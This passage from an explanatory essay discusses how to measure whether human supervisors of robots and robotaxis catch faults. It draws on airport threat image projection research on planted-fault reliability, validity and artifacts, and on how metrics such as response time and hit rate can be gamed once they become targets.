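The supervisors stopped 66% of the faults (95% confidence interval 56% to 75%). They failed to notice 15, misjudged 7 and acted too late on 12, so better alerts would probably help more than training in judgement. All the percentages come from the same people and the same faults, so the company doesn't have to combine results from experiments that may not be comparable.

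Such a test would be fairly simple for staff who only answer requests. A company could add recorded or simulated requests to the normal queue, such as a picture of a stopped school bus with its signals on, and compare the answers with what the picture shows. No real car would act on the answers. If staff were busy half the time, adding one test for every 100 real requests would raise that to 50.5%.

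Testing someone who watches a robot continuously is harder. The fault has to blend into a live picture, and a stop command given in response must not cause an accident with the real robot. Another person would also have to watch the real robot during the test.

Researchers already arrange failures in laboratory experiments, as in the tunnel study. Several of the robotaxi companies that answered Senator Markey audit their agents' work, and Zoox also mentions tests, but the figures they disclosed don't include the share of planted faults that agents caught.

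### The precedent in airport security

Airports have for many years used threat image projection (TIP), in which software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added it. If it did, the screener checks the image again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag.

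In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first tested reliability, here meaning the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. They randomly split each screener's results into two halves and checked how closely the hit rates in the two halves agreed across screeners.

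Reliability rises with the number of planted images. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. Twice as many would raise it to 0.82 (2 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7)). Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person. Robot supervisors may need a different number of tests, because the number for screeners depends on how much screeners differ and how hard the images are. Still, five or ten planted faults per person would very likely be too few to tell good supervisors from lucky ones.

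They then tested validity by comparing screeners' hit rates on planted images with their performance in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

However, the planted images were easier to catch than the items in covert tests, of which screeners caught 79%. A screener who catches 90% of planted images may therefore miss about twice as many real threats as that score suggests. The 79% is not the hit rate for real attackers either, because the airport chose which items to hide and how hard they would be to find. Planted images are therefore better for comparing screeners or tracking changes than for estimating how many threats get through.

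### Why planted faults can mislead

Planted faults sometimes look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) studied images in which the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle to its surroundings. About one image in six had such a flaw. They gave 83 professional screeners a simulated task with 600 planted images from an airport. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but seeming to pass through another object had no significant effect.

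Without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would miss an estimated 12.8% of planted threats, up from 11.7%. This effect is small, but it comes from still images. It could be larger for robots, because a supervisor watching video might notice that a planted obstacle has the wrong shadow or doesn't shake with the camera. Flaws appeared in about 7% of images of packed bags and about 45% of images of loose items in a tray, which suggests that testers should choose scenes where a planted fault fits in.

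People can also learn to recognise the planted faults. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the hit rate on planted images rose over four years. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had got used to the images. As scores rose, differences between screeners shrank, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

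More seriously, testers can only plant faults they have thought of. A robotaxi company that built its tests from past incidents would not have included a car passing a stopped school bus until that had happened. Supervisors could score 95% on stalled cars and blocked lanes but still fail on the next unfamiliar problem. A company can reduce this risk by asking outsiders to design some of the faults and by reporting results for new kinds of fault separately.

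Planted faults also affect the hit rate they are used to measure. They make errors less rare, which helps people stay alert, and this is partly why airports use them. A company that planted faults for a month and then stopped could not assume that the hit rate would stay the same. Screeners who meet threats only through TIP may also treat a bag as safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted. A person supervising a robot could similarly dismiss a real fault as another test.

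### What happens when a metric becomes a target

A metric can be useful until people have a reason to improve the number without improving the work. Waymo and Motional both record how long remote sessions take. Suppose a company rewarded its agents for short response times, and two agents each answered 1,000 requests:

| | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 12 s | 6 s |
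| Dangerous answers | 4 | 15 |
| Correct answers within 30 s | 99.6% | 98.5% |

The hasty agent would get the reward for saving 100 minutes in total, despite giving 11 additional dangerous answers. If the cars are waiting in a safe place, the extra six seconds per request hardly matter. The last row is a better target (assuming that neither agent ever took longer than 30 seconds) because it counts only correct answers, and answering faster than necessary doesn't raise the score. The deadline should depend on how quickly the situation becomes dangerous.

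The productivity targets that Gaube and colleagues warn about create the same kind of incentive. Pina and colleagues found that times and errors tend to be uncorrelated, so a company that sees response times improve has learned little about whether the answers are still right.

A hit rate can be a bad target too. In the EU, screeners whose hit rate on planted images is below a threshold need extra training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A screener could reach 100% by pressing the button for every bag, and only the false alarm rate would reveal this. Buser and colleagues could not calculate that rate, because the system recorded only the total number of bags without planted images that screeners rejected, many of them for good reasons, such as too much liquid.

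Targets are also unfair if the measurement is too imprecise. In the last six months of the data, a screener had to see 324 planted images for their score to reach a reliability of 0.8, but 82% of screeners saw fewer. Many decisions about individuals based on those scores would have depended partly on luck.

### What the Dagstuhl group says about evaluation

The framework from the Dagstuhl seminar evaluates oversight by the harm it prevents, but it doesn't set a test or a passing score. It lists how to evaluate and monitor oversight as an open question. Gaube and colleagues note that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into measurable criteria and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough. They also warn that appointing an overseer can create an illusion of control, and that the overseer may then get the blame for failures that the designers or organisation caused.

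Their practical contribution is a template for documenting oversight. An organisation records the risks, the signals overseers receive, how overseers should interpret those signals, when they should intervene, who has the authority to do so, and how the monitoring tools themselves can fail. The group tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, a useful finding that a response time or workload score would not have provided. Someone still has to test whether oversight works as the completed template describes.

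Most metrics cover only part of what the framework requires. Freeze questions can test whether supervisors detect and interpret the evidence, and hit rates and response times can test whether they act on it. Few metrics test whether supervisors are willing to stop a robot when stopping it is expensive, or whether several people with overlapping duties coordinate well. A planted fault can test coordination if it requires two people to act. It tests willingness less well, because a supervisor who suspects a test knows that stopping the robot will cost the company nothing.
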